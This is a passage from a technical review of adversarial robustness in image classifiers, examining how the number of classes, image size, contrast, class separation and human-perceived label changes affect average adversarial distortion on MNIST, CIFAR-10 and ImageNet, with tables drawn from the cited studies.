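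The two-way task is also unbalanced, because nine tenths of CIFAR-10's test images are outside class 1. A classifier that never predicted class 1 would have a robust accuracy of 90 percent at every ε. Qian and colleagues balanced the two groups when they trained binary classifiers for a later experiment, but they do not mention doing so for this one. Part of the two-label network's advantage could therefore come from a boundary that favours the larger group.

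The later experiment used ROBIN, a ten-class classifier built from ten binary classifiers, one per class. It returns the class whose binary classifier gives the highest score. Because ROBIN and an ordinary network have the same ten labels, comparing them shows whether training on two-way tasks helps when the final task is no simpler. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack in L2.

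| Dataset and network | ε | Ordinary network | ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.5 | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 61.2% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 2.0 | 71.2% | 73.1% |

ROBIN uses ten networks, and most of its gains are about two percentage points. Other ways of dividing the task worked less well. Classifiers for pairs of classes lost a lot of ordinary accuracy, and a two-level hierarchy had poor robustness, so giving each network fewer labels does not reliably make the combined classifier more robust.

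### Adding classes one at a time

Another approach is to leave classes out of the dataset and add them back gradually. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained nine MNIST classifiers, starting with the digits 0 and 1 and adding one digit at a time until they had all ten. In one series they used every training image for the included digits, so the training set grew with each added digit. In the other they always used 10,000 images, divided equally among the digits.

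Li and colleagues attacked each classifier with the fast gradient method at several strengths and measured its accuracy on the altered images rather than the smallest adversarial distortion. They tested each classifier only on images of the digits it had learned. In both series, accuracy under attack fell as the number of digits rose. They saw a similar trend with two other types of output layer. They chose MNIST because classifiers trained on it have similar accuracy on unaltered images for any number of digits, which makes the drop under attack easier to attribute to lower robustness.

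Any wrong label counted as an error, so the results include the effect of having more possible wrong labels. They also include the effect of retraining, because every added digit required a new network with new boundaries. Li and colleagues did not separate the two effects, which they could have done by also testing the ten-digit network on images of 0 and 1 while ignoring its other eight scores.

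The digits were also always added in the same order, starting with 0 and 1, which have very different shapes, and ending with 9, which can look like a 4 or a 7. Part of the decline may therefore come from pairs of digits that are harder to tell apart. Qian and colleagues reduced this problem by shuffling the classes 20 times.

Li and colleagues chose the fast gradient method, a weak attack, partly because strong attacks might hide the contrast between classifiers. But a weak attack may overstate robustness more for some class counts than for others, which makes their results more uncertain.

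They also showed that robustness can vary widely when the number of classes stays the same. They trained ResNet-50 on three datasets, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class. The classes were 11 brightness bands of random noise in the first dataset, 11 ImageNet categories in the second, and 11 photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs in the third. Accuracy under attack was highest for the brightness bands and lowest for the editing styles.

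Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, had already run a similar experiment on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They trained networks on labels 0 to n and increased n step by step. They used four attacks, including PGD and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. They measured the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack, so images the network misclassified before the attack did not lower the score.

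This share fell as the number of classes grew on all three datasets, although Sun and colleagues acknowledge some random variation. As in the MNIST series, they measured accuracy under attack instead of distance and retrained the network at every step, which moved the decision boundaries.

Their training sets also grew with K. When they used all the classes and increased only the number of training images, robustness first fell and later rose, so the extra training data could have caused part of the decline they saw as K grew. Li and colleagues' series with 10,000 images avoids this growth, but the number of training images per digit drops from 5,000 to 1,000. No experiment that varies K can keep both the total and the number per class constant.

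These experiments all found an effect in the same direction, but none provides a factor for correcting an average distance. Two measured only accuracy under attack. Qian and colleagues measured distances, but they deliberately used a scoring rule that excludes the extra competing classes that lower the untargeted distance.

### CIFAR and ImageNet under black-box attacks

In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) found that networks for ImageNet needed larger changes than networks for CIFAR-10 with two of their three attacks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the class count were the main influence. They tested 12 network designs on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 32 × 32 photographs. The attacks were black-box, which means they used only the network's outputs and not its gradients. For each dataset, they selected 1,000 images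 that every network classified correctly.

Two attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, needed much smaller changes on the two CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet. A third, SimBA, needed larger changes on CIFAR. Juraev and colleagues attribute the SimBA result to the number of classes, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are close together and a small change is enough to reach another one. They attribute the other two results mainly to image size.

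However, if crowded classes made the minimal adversarial distortion small on ImageNet, all three attacks should have been able to find small changes there. HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack may have stopped too early. HopSkipJump ran for at most 20 iterations and Boundary Attack for at most 1,000, and a 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many values to search as a CIFAR image.

Juraev and colleagues measured the size of a change as 1 minus the structural similarity index rather than with a norm, which makes the comparison harder still. The index compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images, so two changes with the same L2 size can have different values on this measure, depending on where they fall in the image.

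The networks differed too. Juraev and colleagues used pre-trained networks for ImageNet and trained the CIFAR networks from scratch. Network design alone made a large difference. On ImageNet, the average change that HopSkipJump needed ranged from 0.015 for ShuffleNet V2 to 0.083 for Xception, which is 5.5 times as large, although both networks have the same 1,000 labels.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a better pair for studying K because their images are the same size. But the 12 networks were 92 to 95 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 and only 71 to 79 percent on CIFAR-100. Keeping only images that every network classified correctly therefore removes more of the difficult images from CIFAR-100, which could hide some of the effect of its extra classes.

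### A limit that falls as K grows

A theoretical analysis can vary only the number of classes while keeping the images fixed. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves an upper limit on the robustness of every classifier, provided that the images come from a smooth generator. The generator g turns a latent vector z, whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, into an image g(z). Smooth means that moving z by a distance s changes the image by at most ω(s), where ω(s) is small when s is small.

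Suppose that the classifier gives each of its K labels to an equal share of the images. The proof then has four steps.

1. Pick one class. The latent vectors of all the other classes form a region with probability 1 − 1/K. Let a be the value that a standard normal number stays below with this probability, so Φ(a) = 1 − 1/K, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
2. Extend this region by s in every direction. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, its probability grows to at least Φ(a + s). The region that grows least is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.
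3. The added part lies entirely inside the chosen class and contains only points within s of another label. Its probability is at least Φ(a + s) − Φ(a).
4. Add up these probabilities over all K classes. At least a share K · (Φ(a + s) − Φ(a)) of images lies within latent distance s of another label, and so within image distance ω(s).

By the same argument, the average latent distance is at most K · φ(a) − a, where φ is the normal density. The table gives values for both results.

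| Class count K | Share of images within s = 0.5, at least | Share within s = 1, at least | Average latent distance, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 68% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 63% | 89% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 76% | 96% | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 98% | 0.28 |

Dividing the latent space into more regions makes each one less probable and puts a larger share of its probability near an edge. The upper limit on average robustness falls slowly toward zero as the number of classes K grows. Going from 10 to 1,000 classes lowers it by about 40 percent. Two classes can reach the limit exactly if each fills a half-space. Three or more regions cannot all be half-spaces, so their highest possible robustness is below the value in the table.

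This limit applies to the best possible classifier, and real networks can be far below it. Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 latent numbers on CIFAR-10. They calculated the distance within which at least a quarter of the images must have an adversarial example, as a fraction of the typical image length. The limit was 0.10. The distances measured with DeepFool for three networks ranged from 0.0002 to 0.002, which is 50 to 500 times smaller. A classifier this far below the limit could become more or less robust as K changes for reasons unrelated to the limit.

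The generator also matters more than the class count in these results. SVHN and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, but the limit was 0.36 for SVHN and 0.10 for CIFAR-10. Their latent limit is the same, so the difference comes from the estimated smoothness of the generators and the length of the images. With the same generator, going from 10 to 1,000 equal classes would lower the latent limit for the easiest quarter of images by a factor of only 1.9.

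The smoothness assumption may fail for real photographs. If each class had a separate generator, a tiny step in latent space could change the image from one kind to another. ω would then not approach zero as the step shrinks, so the limit in image space might not approach zero as the number of classes grows.

Fawzi and colleagues contrast their 2018 result with an earlier bound from *Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise* (2016), in which the probability of fooling the classifier decreased as K grew. The earlier bound applies to certain families of classifiers and takes their robustness to random noise as given, while the 2018 result applies to any classifier but makes assumptions about the images. If extra classes also make a network less robust to random noise, holding that robustness fixed hides part of their effect. Whether a bound rises or falls with K is also weak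 evidence about real networks. A guarantee that an attack will succeed can weaken as K grows just because the proof has to cover more classes, even if the attack gets no harder.

### When images of several classes meet

Other limits apply at a fixed distortion size ε. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, calculate the smallest average loss that any classifier could have if an attacker can change every image by up to ε. Their work extends earlier results of this kind, which covered the share of errors, to the cross-entropy loss.

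The limit comes from images of different classes that an attacker can turn into the same image. If two equally likely images from different classes are no more than 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint, where the classifier must give both the same output. It can be right about at most one of them, so its error on the pair is at least one half. If equally likely images from m classes can all reach one point, the error is at least 1 − 1/m. The classifier minimizes cross-entropy at that point by giving each of the m labels a probability of 1/m, which produces a loss of log m.

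| Classes that meet at one point | Smallest error | Smallest cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 67% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.30 |

More classes allow larger groups to meet, but also make the exact limit harder to compute. The calculation has to include every possible group of classes, 1,023 for ten classes and about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that leaving out the larger groups still gives a valid lower bound, although it may be too low.

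A larger K raises this limit only if the new classes contain images within 2ε of images in the old ones. If all images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, distortions of at most ε cannot turn any two of them into the same image, so the limit is zero whether there are ten classes or 1,000.

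## MNIST against CIFAR-10: image size, contrast and class separation

Carlini and Wagner's average adversarial distortion for the easiest target class was 8 times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10 in L2, and 14 times as large in L∞. The number of classes cannot explain this difference, because both datasets have ten. The datasets differ in image size, colour, contrast and what the labels describe, and researchers usually train a different network on each. Several experiments hold some of these factors fixed and change others.

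### The same networks on digits and photographs

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, trained three network designs on both MNIST and CIFAR-10: LeNet, ResNet-50 and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units. They enlarged the MNIST images to 32 × 32 pixels and gave them three colour channels so that each design could take images from either dataset. They trained each design 20 times per dataset, using the same 20 sets of random starting weights and training settings for both. They did not use adversarial training.

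To compare networks with different ordinary accuracy, they defined a score R. Let f(ε) be a network's accuracy under an attack of size ε. Over an interval from ε₀ to ε₁,

R = (area under f between ε₀ and ε₁) / (f(ε₀) · (ε₁ − ε₀)).

R is 1 if the attack never lowers the accuracy and close to 0 if it fools the network almost at once. Suppose one network's accuracy falls evenly from 99 to 49.5 percent over the interval, and another's from 80 to 40 percent. Their average accuracies are 74 and 60 percent, but R is 0.75 for both because each loses the same proportion. Kunhardt and colleagues point out that R would mislead if random guessing succeeded more often on one dataset than on the other. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes, so random guessing succeeds 10 percent of the time on both.

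They used the fast gradient method at nine values of ε between 0 and 0.3 in L∞. If accuracy never rises as ε grows, 0.3 × R is the average attack distance over the images the network classified correctly before the attack, counting any distance above 0.3 as 0.3.

They also made a third dataset of images that each blend an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph equally. Some networks learned to classify the digit and others the object. The pairings changed with every pass through the data, so a network could not learn to associate a digit with an object. The table gives R at or near the end of training.

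| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Blend, naming the digit | Blend, naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.52 | 0.097 | about 0.25 | 0.087 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.139 | 0.30 | 0.084 |
| Fully connected | 0.31 | 0.034 | 0.15 | 0.023 |

Even when the networks have the same design and starting weights, R is 4 to 9 times as high on MNIST as on CIFAR-10. Starting from a network already trained on the other dataset changed the final score by only about 3 percent on MNIST and at most 17 percent on CIFAR-10.

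The size of the ratio is less certain. The fast gradient method is weak, as Kunhardt and colleagues acknowledge, and their smallest non-zero ε was 0.0125. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed only 0.0092 on average to fool a CIFAR-10 network. If a network misclassified every image at 0.0125, R would still be 0.021, because the calculation joins neighbouring measurements with straight lines. The fully connected network's scores of 0.034 and 0.023 are close to that minimum, so testing smaller values of ε could show a larger gap. The ratio also depends on how long training lasts. For the fully connected network, it was 3 after one pass through the data and 9 after 300.

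On the blended images, R is about 3 to 6.5 times as high for naming the digit as for naming the object. Image size, colours and contrast are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the task. The ten digits are easier to keep apart under attack than the ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that the image distribution matters too, because networks trained on blends were less robust than those trained on plain digits or photographs. They suggest that the conflicting second image is responsible, but lower contrast is a simpler explanation for the digits. Blending halves their contrast, so a white stroke on a black background is 0.5 brighter than its surroundings instead of 1. Changes half as large could then fool even a network that ignored the photograph. R for the digit task is 48 to 52 percent of its value on plain MNIST for all three designs, which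 is about what halved contrast alone would produce. The scores for the object task fell less, by 10 to 39 percent, but they were already near the minimum.

### Enlarging the digits

A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an MNIST image, and many researchers have suspected that this alone makes CIFAR-10 easier to attack. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* by enlarging MNIST. They replaced every pixel with a b × b block of copies, so b = 2 gives 56 × 56 images and b = 4 gives 112 × 112.

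They also proved that the largest share of digits any classifier can protect is the same for the original digits under L2 changes of size ε as for the enlarged digits under changes of size bε. Any classifier for the enlarged digits also works on the originals if they are enlarged first, and a change that fools it on an original digit becomes b times as long in the enlarged one. The share for the enlarged digits therefore can't be larger. The block-averaging classifier from the discussion of Carlini and Wagner's distances shows that it can't be smaller.

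The limit therefore grows with the side length of the image, as √d does. Enlarging the digits does not change how hard they are to protect.

Shafahi and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks became far easier to fool as the MNIST digits were enlarged, even though they changed only the fully connected layer to fit the new size. With adversarial training, the robustness curve became twice as wide each time the side of the image doubled, as the theorem predicts. So the ordinary networks lost robustness because of how they were trained, not because larger images are inherently harder to defend.

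They then compared the 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Both tasks have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 network was still far easier to fool in L2, with or without adversarial training. This is strong evidence that the number of values alone does not explain the gap between the datasets. However, copied pixels add no detail, so the experiment does not show what happens when the extra pixels of a larger image contain new information.

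Shafahi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to how widely the images of a class are spread over the space of possible images. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, relative to spreading it evenly over every possible image. If the classifier assigns the class's label to at most half of that space, the share of the class's images that it misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within L2 distance ε is at least

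1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For an evenly spread class, U is 1 and the share at ε = 1 is 99.97 percent. A more concentrated class has a larger U, which lowers the share that the formula guarantees. At ε = 1.36, the average distance on Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network, the formula guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 950,000. Real digits are far more concentrated than that. If 100 pixels are always in the darkest tenth of the brightness range, U is at least 10¹⁰⁰.

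The formula therefore cannot predict the distances on MNIST. Photographs may still be harder to protect because they vary more and their neighbouring pixels are less alike. This would fit the comparison at equal size. But Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images or the limit it sets.

### Input size on five datasets

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied how image size affects robustness to L∞ perturbations. They resized the images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and trained a network for each size. They measured accuracy under four attacks, including PGD and DeepFool, at ε from 2/255 to 16/255.

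On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks without a defence were more robust on smaller images, with one exception. On CIFAR-100, they were more robust at the original 32 × 32 than at 16 × 16 or 64 × 64. Pan and Zufelt suggest that shrinking these photographs removes details the network needs to separate 100 similar classes. On ImageNet, the attacks reduced accuracy to between 0 and 3.1 percent at every size, too low to show a trend. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because no network trained from scratch on resized images exceeded 65 percent accuracy, so Pan and Zufelt had to start from the weights of the 32 × 32 network instead.

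Cleaning the images before classification, with JPEG compression or a smoothing method called total variance minimisation, changed the pattern. Larger images usually did better at small ε but lost accuracy faster as ε grew, so size has no fixed effect on robustness. The results for enlarged digits also agree with those of Shafahi and colleagues. In L∞, if each pixel in a block changes by at most ε, the block's average also changes by at most ε, so enlarging a digit by copying its pixels leaves the best possible robustness the same. Pan and Zufelt interpolated between pixels instead of copying them, which is similar but not identical. The networks' weaker results on larger digits again seem to come from what they learned in training.

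### Contrast and pixel values

Pan and Zufelt repeated their experiments with the images at half, normal and double contrast. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed. It was 97.97, 98.34 and 98.44 percent on MNIST, and 94.18, 94.77 and 93.10 percent on CIFAR-10. Under attack at ε = 2/255, the half-contrast MNIST network was 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the others. With the fast gradient method at 16/255, the gap reached 33 points. Higher contrast mostly helped on CIFAR-10 as well, though in several cases accuracy at 16/255 was lower with double contrast than with normal contrast.

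Much of this effect can come from the unit of measurement. Suppose we halve the contrast by moving every pixel value halfway towards the same grey. A network could first double the contrast and then work as before, but every distance to its decision boundary would be half as long. An ε of 8/255 on the low-contrast images would do the same damage as 16/255 on the originals. Doubling the contrast of the originals would not exactly double the distances, because values that would pass 0 or 1 are cut off and detail is lost.

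Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the pixel values in ways that keep the content of the image recognisable. They trained and tested new networks on each version. For CIFAR-10 they used saturation, which pushes every value x towards 0 or 1:

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

Level p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. At p = 16, the values 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.09 and 0.91, so the difference between them grows from 0.2 to 0.82. The same L∞ change is then about a quarter as large relative to that difference.

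Ordinary training gave nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to saturation level 16. With adversarial training, robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 rose from 43.2 percent on the original images to 79.7 percent at level 16, while accuracy without an attack fell from 85.4 to 80.0 percent. Saturation below the original level had the opposite effect, and robust accuracy was 33.0 percent at p = 1. All these figures are for the same ten classes, the same photographs and the same number of pixels.

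Ding and colleagues blurred the edges of the strokes in MNIST, which creates more grey pixels. Ordinary accuracy stayed stable, but robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 dropped significantly. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 instead increased robustness. A certification method showed that the error under attack was at most 3.00 percent on these black-and-white digits, compared with at most 37.70 percent on the original ones.

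Black-and-white images are easier to defend against L∞ attacks. If each pixel can change by at most 0.3, a 0 becomes at most 0.3 and a 1 becomes at least 0.7, so rounding each pixel restores the original image. A classifier that rounds first is as accurate under attack as on unaltered images. Original MNIST digits are close to this case because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Photographs have many values in between, which rounding cannot restore.

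In another example, Ding and colleagues ran an edge detector over Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures, turning them into black-and-white outlines. Both versions have ten classes and the same subject matter.

| Measurement | Fashion-MNIST | Outlines only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 92.7% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy, adversarial training | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 65.3% | 86.6% |

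The outlines are harder to classify but much easier to protect against attack, so how hard a dataset is to classify is a poor predictor of how hard it is to defend.

Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 images by raising every pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. Accuracy after ordinary training remained almost the same, but robust accuracy after adversarial training varied widely.

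Saturation leaves the attacker fewer valid images, because a pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. Ding and colleagues tested whether this explains saturation's effect on robustness by letting the attack go outside the valid range. The differences in robustness remained, so the limit on valid images does not account for them.

### How far apart the classes are

A distortion can also be compared with the distance between images that have different labels. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured how far images are from the nearest image of another class. They used 10,000 images from each of the four datasets in the table, after removing duplicates and corrupted images. The last three columns express common L∞ budgets as a percentage of the smallest L∞ distance.

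| Dataset | Smallest L∞ distance | Smallest L2 distance | ε = 8/255 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 3.03 | 4% | 11% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 2.00 | 9% | 28% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 12% | 37% | 111% |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.90 | 45% | 143% | 429% |

On MNIST, an L∞ change of 0.3 is about a third of the distance between the closest digits of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the same change can turn one photograph into a photograph of another class. Risse and colleagues therefore argue that ε, the largest change allowed, must suit the dataset, and note that papers rarely explain their choice of ε.

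They place the point at which a CIFAR-10 classifier must give up some accuracy or robustness at about 0.25. But this conflict can start at half the smallest distance between images of different classes, because an attacker can move both images to their midpoint. That half-distance is 0.135 on CIFAR-10 and 0.44 on MNIST, so Kunhardt and colleagues' interval from 0 to 0.3 stays below it on MNIST but extends well beyond it on CIFAR-10. The smallest distance describes only the closest pair, however, so it gives little indication of how many photographs have such a conflict.

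The order reverses in L2, where the closest CIFAR-10 photographs are slightly farther apart than the closest MNIST digits. Class separation therefore cannot explain why Carlini and Wagner's L2 distances were larger on MNIST.

One might try to correct for separation by dividing each attack distance by it. Halving the contrast halves both the distortion and the separation, so their ratio stays the same, which is an advantage over dividing by the length of the image. The table shows Carlini and Wagner's distances for the easiest target divided by either the smallest or the largest separation that Risse and colleagues report. The largest separations in L∞ are 1.00 on MNIST and 0.70 on CIFAR-10, and in L2 they are 10.18 and 18.57.

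| Norm | MNIST ÷ CIFAR-10, no correction | After dividing by the smallest separation | After dividing by the largest separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 15 |
| L∞ | 14 | 4.3 | 9.9 |

Correcting for class separation narrows the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 in L∞ and widens it in L2, by amounts that depend on which measure of separation is used. The smallest separation tends to shrink as a dataset grows, because each added image could form a closer pair with an image from another class, so a classifier's corrected score could rise just because the dataset has more images.

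Datasets with equally separated classes can also differ in robustness. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the original and the black-and-white digits until their distances between classes matched those of blurred digits. At a matched distance of 7.12, robust accuracy was 91.3 percent on the blurred digits, 94.6 percent on the original digits and 98.6 percent on the black-and-white digits. Rounding explains the last figure, because the black-and-white digits have values of about 0.09 and 0.91 after the contrast reduction, and a change of 0.3 still leaves them on the correct side of 0.5.

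The most serious problem with measuring class separation by the distance to the nearest image of another class is that this distance is usually larger than the smallest change that would alter the correct label. As an MNIST image is changed, a person may see a different digit long before the image matches any example of another digit in the dataset.

### When the true label changes

A good classifier should change its answer when a change to the image turns a 3 into a 5, but minimal adversarial distortion counts every change of label as a failure, so a higher average always looks better. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied invariance-based adversarial examples, which are altered images that people label differently from the originals although the classifier keeps its original label.

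Every image has a smallest change that makes people label it differently. A classifier that resists changes beyond this size must mislabel at least the image altered in this way. Suppose a digit becomes a different digit at an L∞ distance of 0.3. A classifier that keeps the old label up to 0.5 has a larger minimal distortion than one that switches at 0.3, but it is the worse classifier.

Tramèr and colleagues created such examples by starting from an MNIST digit and searching for the nearest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. For L∞, they then moved the original towards that digit, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4. For L0, they divided the difference between the two digits into groups of pixels and looked for a few groups that were enough to change the digit. They made 100 examples automatically for each norm. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits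 by hand, using an image editor that limited the size of the change.

Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Changes | Automatic examples | Examples made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (25.9 pixels on average when successful) | 55% | – |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
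| L∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All 40 evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unmodified images, and more than 90 percent agreed on the other two, so ambiguous originals do not explain these results. The budgets are also far below 0.88, the smallest L∞ distance between MNIST classes. Turning an image into one of another digit in the dataset requires changing at least one pixel almost from black to white. A person can see a different digit after a smaller change, because a new stroke at a brightness of 0.4 is clearly visible on a black background.

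Tramèr and colleagues next compared several networks' labels with people's new labels on the successful examples. The table shows how often they agreed.

| Network | L0 | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training in L∞ at ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another defended model | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network agreed with people most often in every column. The adversarially trained network never agreed with people at ε = 0.3, the size of change it was trained to ignore. Its training did not cover the L0 changes or those at 0.4. The L∞ percentages for 0.3 are imprecise because only 21 of the 100 automatic examples succeeded. Agreement is higher at 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to make a network switch its label too.

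Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at different values of ε and found that those that resisted larger changes agreed with people less often. Even networks trained at an ε below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported that training MNIST models to resist small changes makes them less robust to invariance-based examples.

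A proof of robustness does not prevent this failure. One MNIST model was certified to keep the correct test label on at least 87 percent of images under every L∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples of that size, its output matched the original test label 96 percent of the time but matched the human evaluators' label only 63 percent of the time. On the 50 examples made by hand, it matched the human label 12 percent of the time, about the rate of random guessing. The certificate is valid, but it treats the original label as correct after every permitted change.

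Such a model can still score well on MNIST because no two digits of different classes are closer than 0.88. Balls of radius 0.4 around them do not overlap, so a classifier can fit the data without changing its label inside any ball. In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought robust networks closer to human judgement. Those trained at large ε still did worse than an undefended network.

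These results do not undermine the usual comparison for ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner's average L∞ distance on MNIST was 0.13, and their average L0 distance for the easiest target was 8.5 pixels. Both are well below the sizes at which people read many digits differently, so an increase from these values probably means that the network is more robust. An average L∞ distance of 0.4 on MNIST is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from digits that the classifier should have relabelled.

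The largest L∞ change that a classifier should withstand is smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, or about 0.1, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. That is less than half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes, which is 0.27, and less than the 0.13 needed on average to fool an ordinary MNIST network. A CIFAR-10 network that matched MNIST's L∞ distance might therefore have to ignore changes that people would not.

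The ideal correction would divide each distortion by the size of the change needed to alter a person's label for that image, but nobody has a formula for this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard as building a perfect classifier to find a distance that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. With such a distance, one could classify any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Standard norms are far from such a distance. In one of the paper's ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple has the same L2 size, 19, as adding random noise that is invisible to the eye.

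### A limit that also applies to people

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit on robustness that holds for every way of dividing images into classes, including human judgement. If a class contains at most half of all the n × n pixel images a computer can store, then for every c > 0, the share of its images that keep their label under every change of up to 2 + cn pixels is less than 2 · exp(−2c²).

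This proof, like the one by Fawzi and colleagues, relies on the fact that most members of such a class lie near its edge. It measures the distance between two images as the number of pixels that differ, so the result needs no assumption about how the images were generated.

Setting the share to 1 percent gives c = 1.63. The table gives the number of pixels for three image sizes and a similar limit for L2 at 256 brightness levels. More than 99 percent of the images in the class change their label within these distances.

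| Images | Pixels to change | Share of all pixels | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 47 | 6.0% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 54 | 5.3% | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 366 | 0.7% | 6.3 |

The theorem's limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are nearly equal, so they cannot explain an eightfold difference in L2 attack distance. They also apply to the set of all storable images, most of which look like random static. Digits and photographs are a tiny fraction of that set, so every image in a test set could be far from the edge of its class without contradicting the theorem.

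To apply the result to people, Dai and Gifford imagine a person who looks at images on a screen, labels some and leaves the rest unlabelled, and always gives the same answer for the same image. If the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled, which is likely because most are static, the theorem applies to the class of labelled images, and most of them would lose their label after a small change. A small change can also add meaning. Dai and Gifford show this by drawing the outline of a parachute over a photograph and over random static, where it is recognisable in both.

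Dai and Gifford conclude that a computer vision system that matches human perception should not resist all small changes, because people do not either. Line drawings are an example in L0, since they alter few pixels but change what a person sees. These changes can still be large in L2, and Dai and Gifford leave open which small L2 changes would alter what a person sees.

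## Eighteen ImageNet models: which test images enter the average

An average distortion also depends on which test images go into it. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compares 18 ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017. The networks share 1,000 labels and the same test photographs, but each mislabels different photographs.

The networks came from seven families: AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet. Their accuracy ranged from 41.5 percent for the smallest MobileNet to 82.7 percent for NASNet. Su and colleagues drew 1,000 validation images at random and, for each network, excluded the ones it misclassified. They ran untargeted attacks and attacks targeting a random label or the least likely label. They published distances for the random and least likely targets, so their main results are not minimal adversarial distortions.

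### More accurate networks had smaller distances

For L∞ they used the iterative gradient method, and for L2 Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both succeeded almost every time. The distances fitted a simple formula, which for L∞ and random targets is

distance = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error rate).

Halving the error rate lowers this distance by 0.029 × 0.69 = 0.02. The table shows the results of the L∞ formula and the matching formulas for L2 and CLEVER for four of the networks. Su and colleagues divided L2 distances by the number of pixels, so the last two columns are in millionths.

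| Network | Accuracy | L∞ distance | L2 distance per pixel | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 0.038 | 12 | 8.6 |
| VGG 16 | 71.5% | 0.026 | 7 | 6.7 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 77.8% | 0.018 | 4 | 5.6 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 0.011 | 2 | 4.4 |

All three measures fall as accuracy rises, but by different amounts. AlexNet's value is 3.4 times NASNet's in L∞, about 7 times in L2 and twice by CLEVER. The CLEVER formula also gives NASNet a score above its attack distance, which a valid lower bound cannot exceed.

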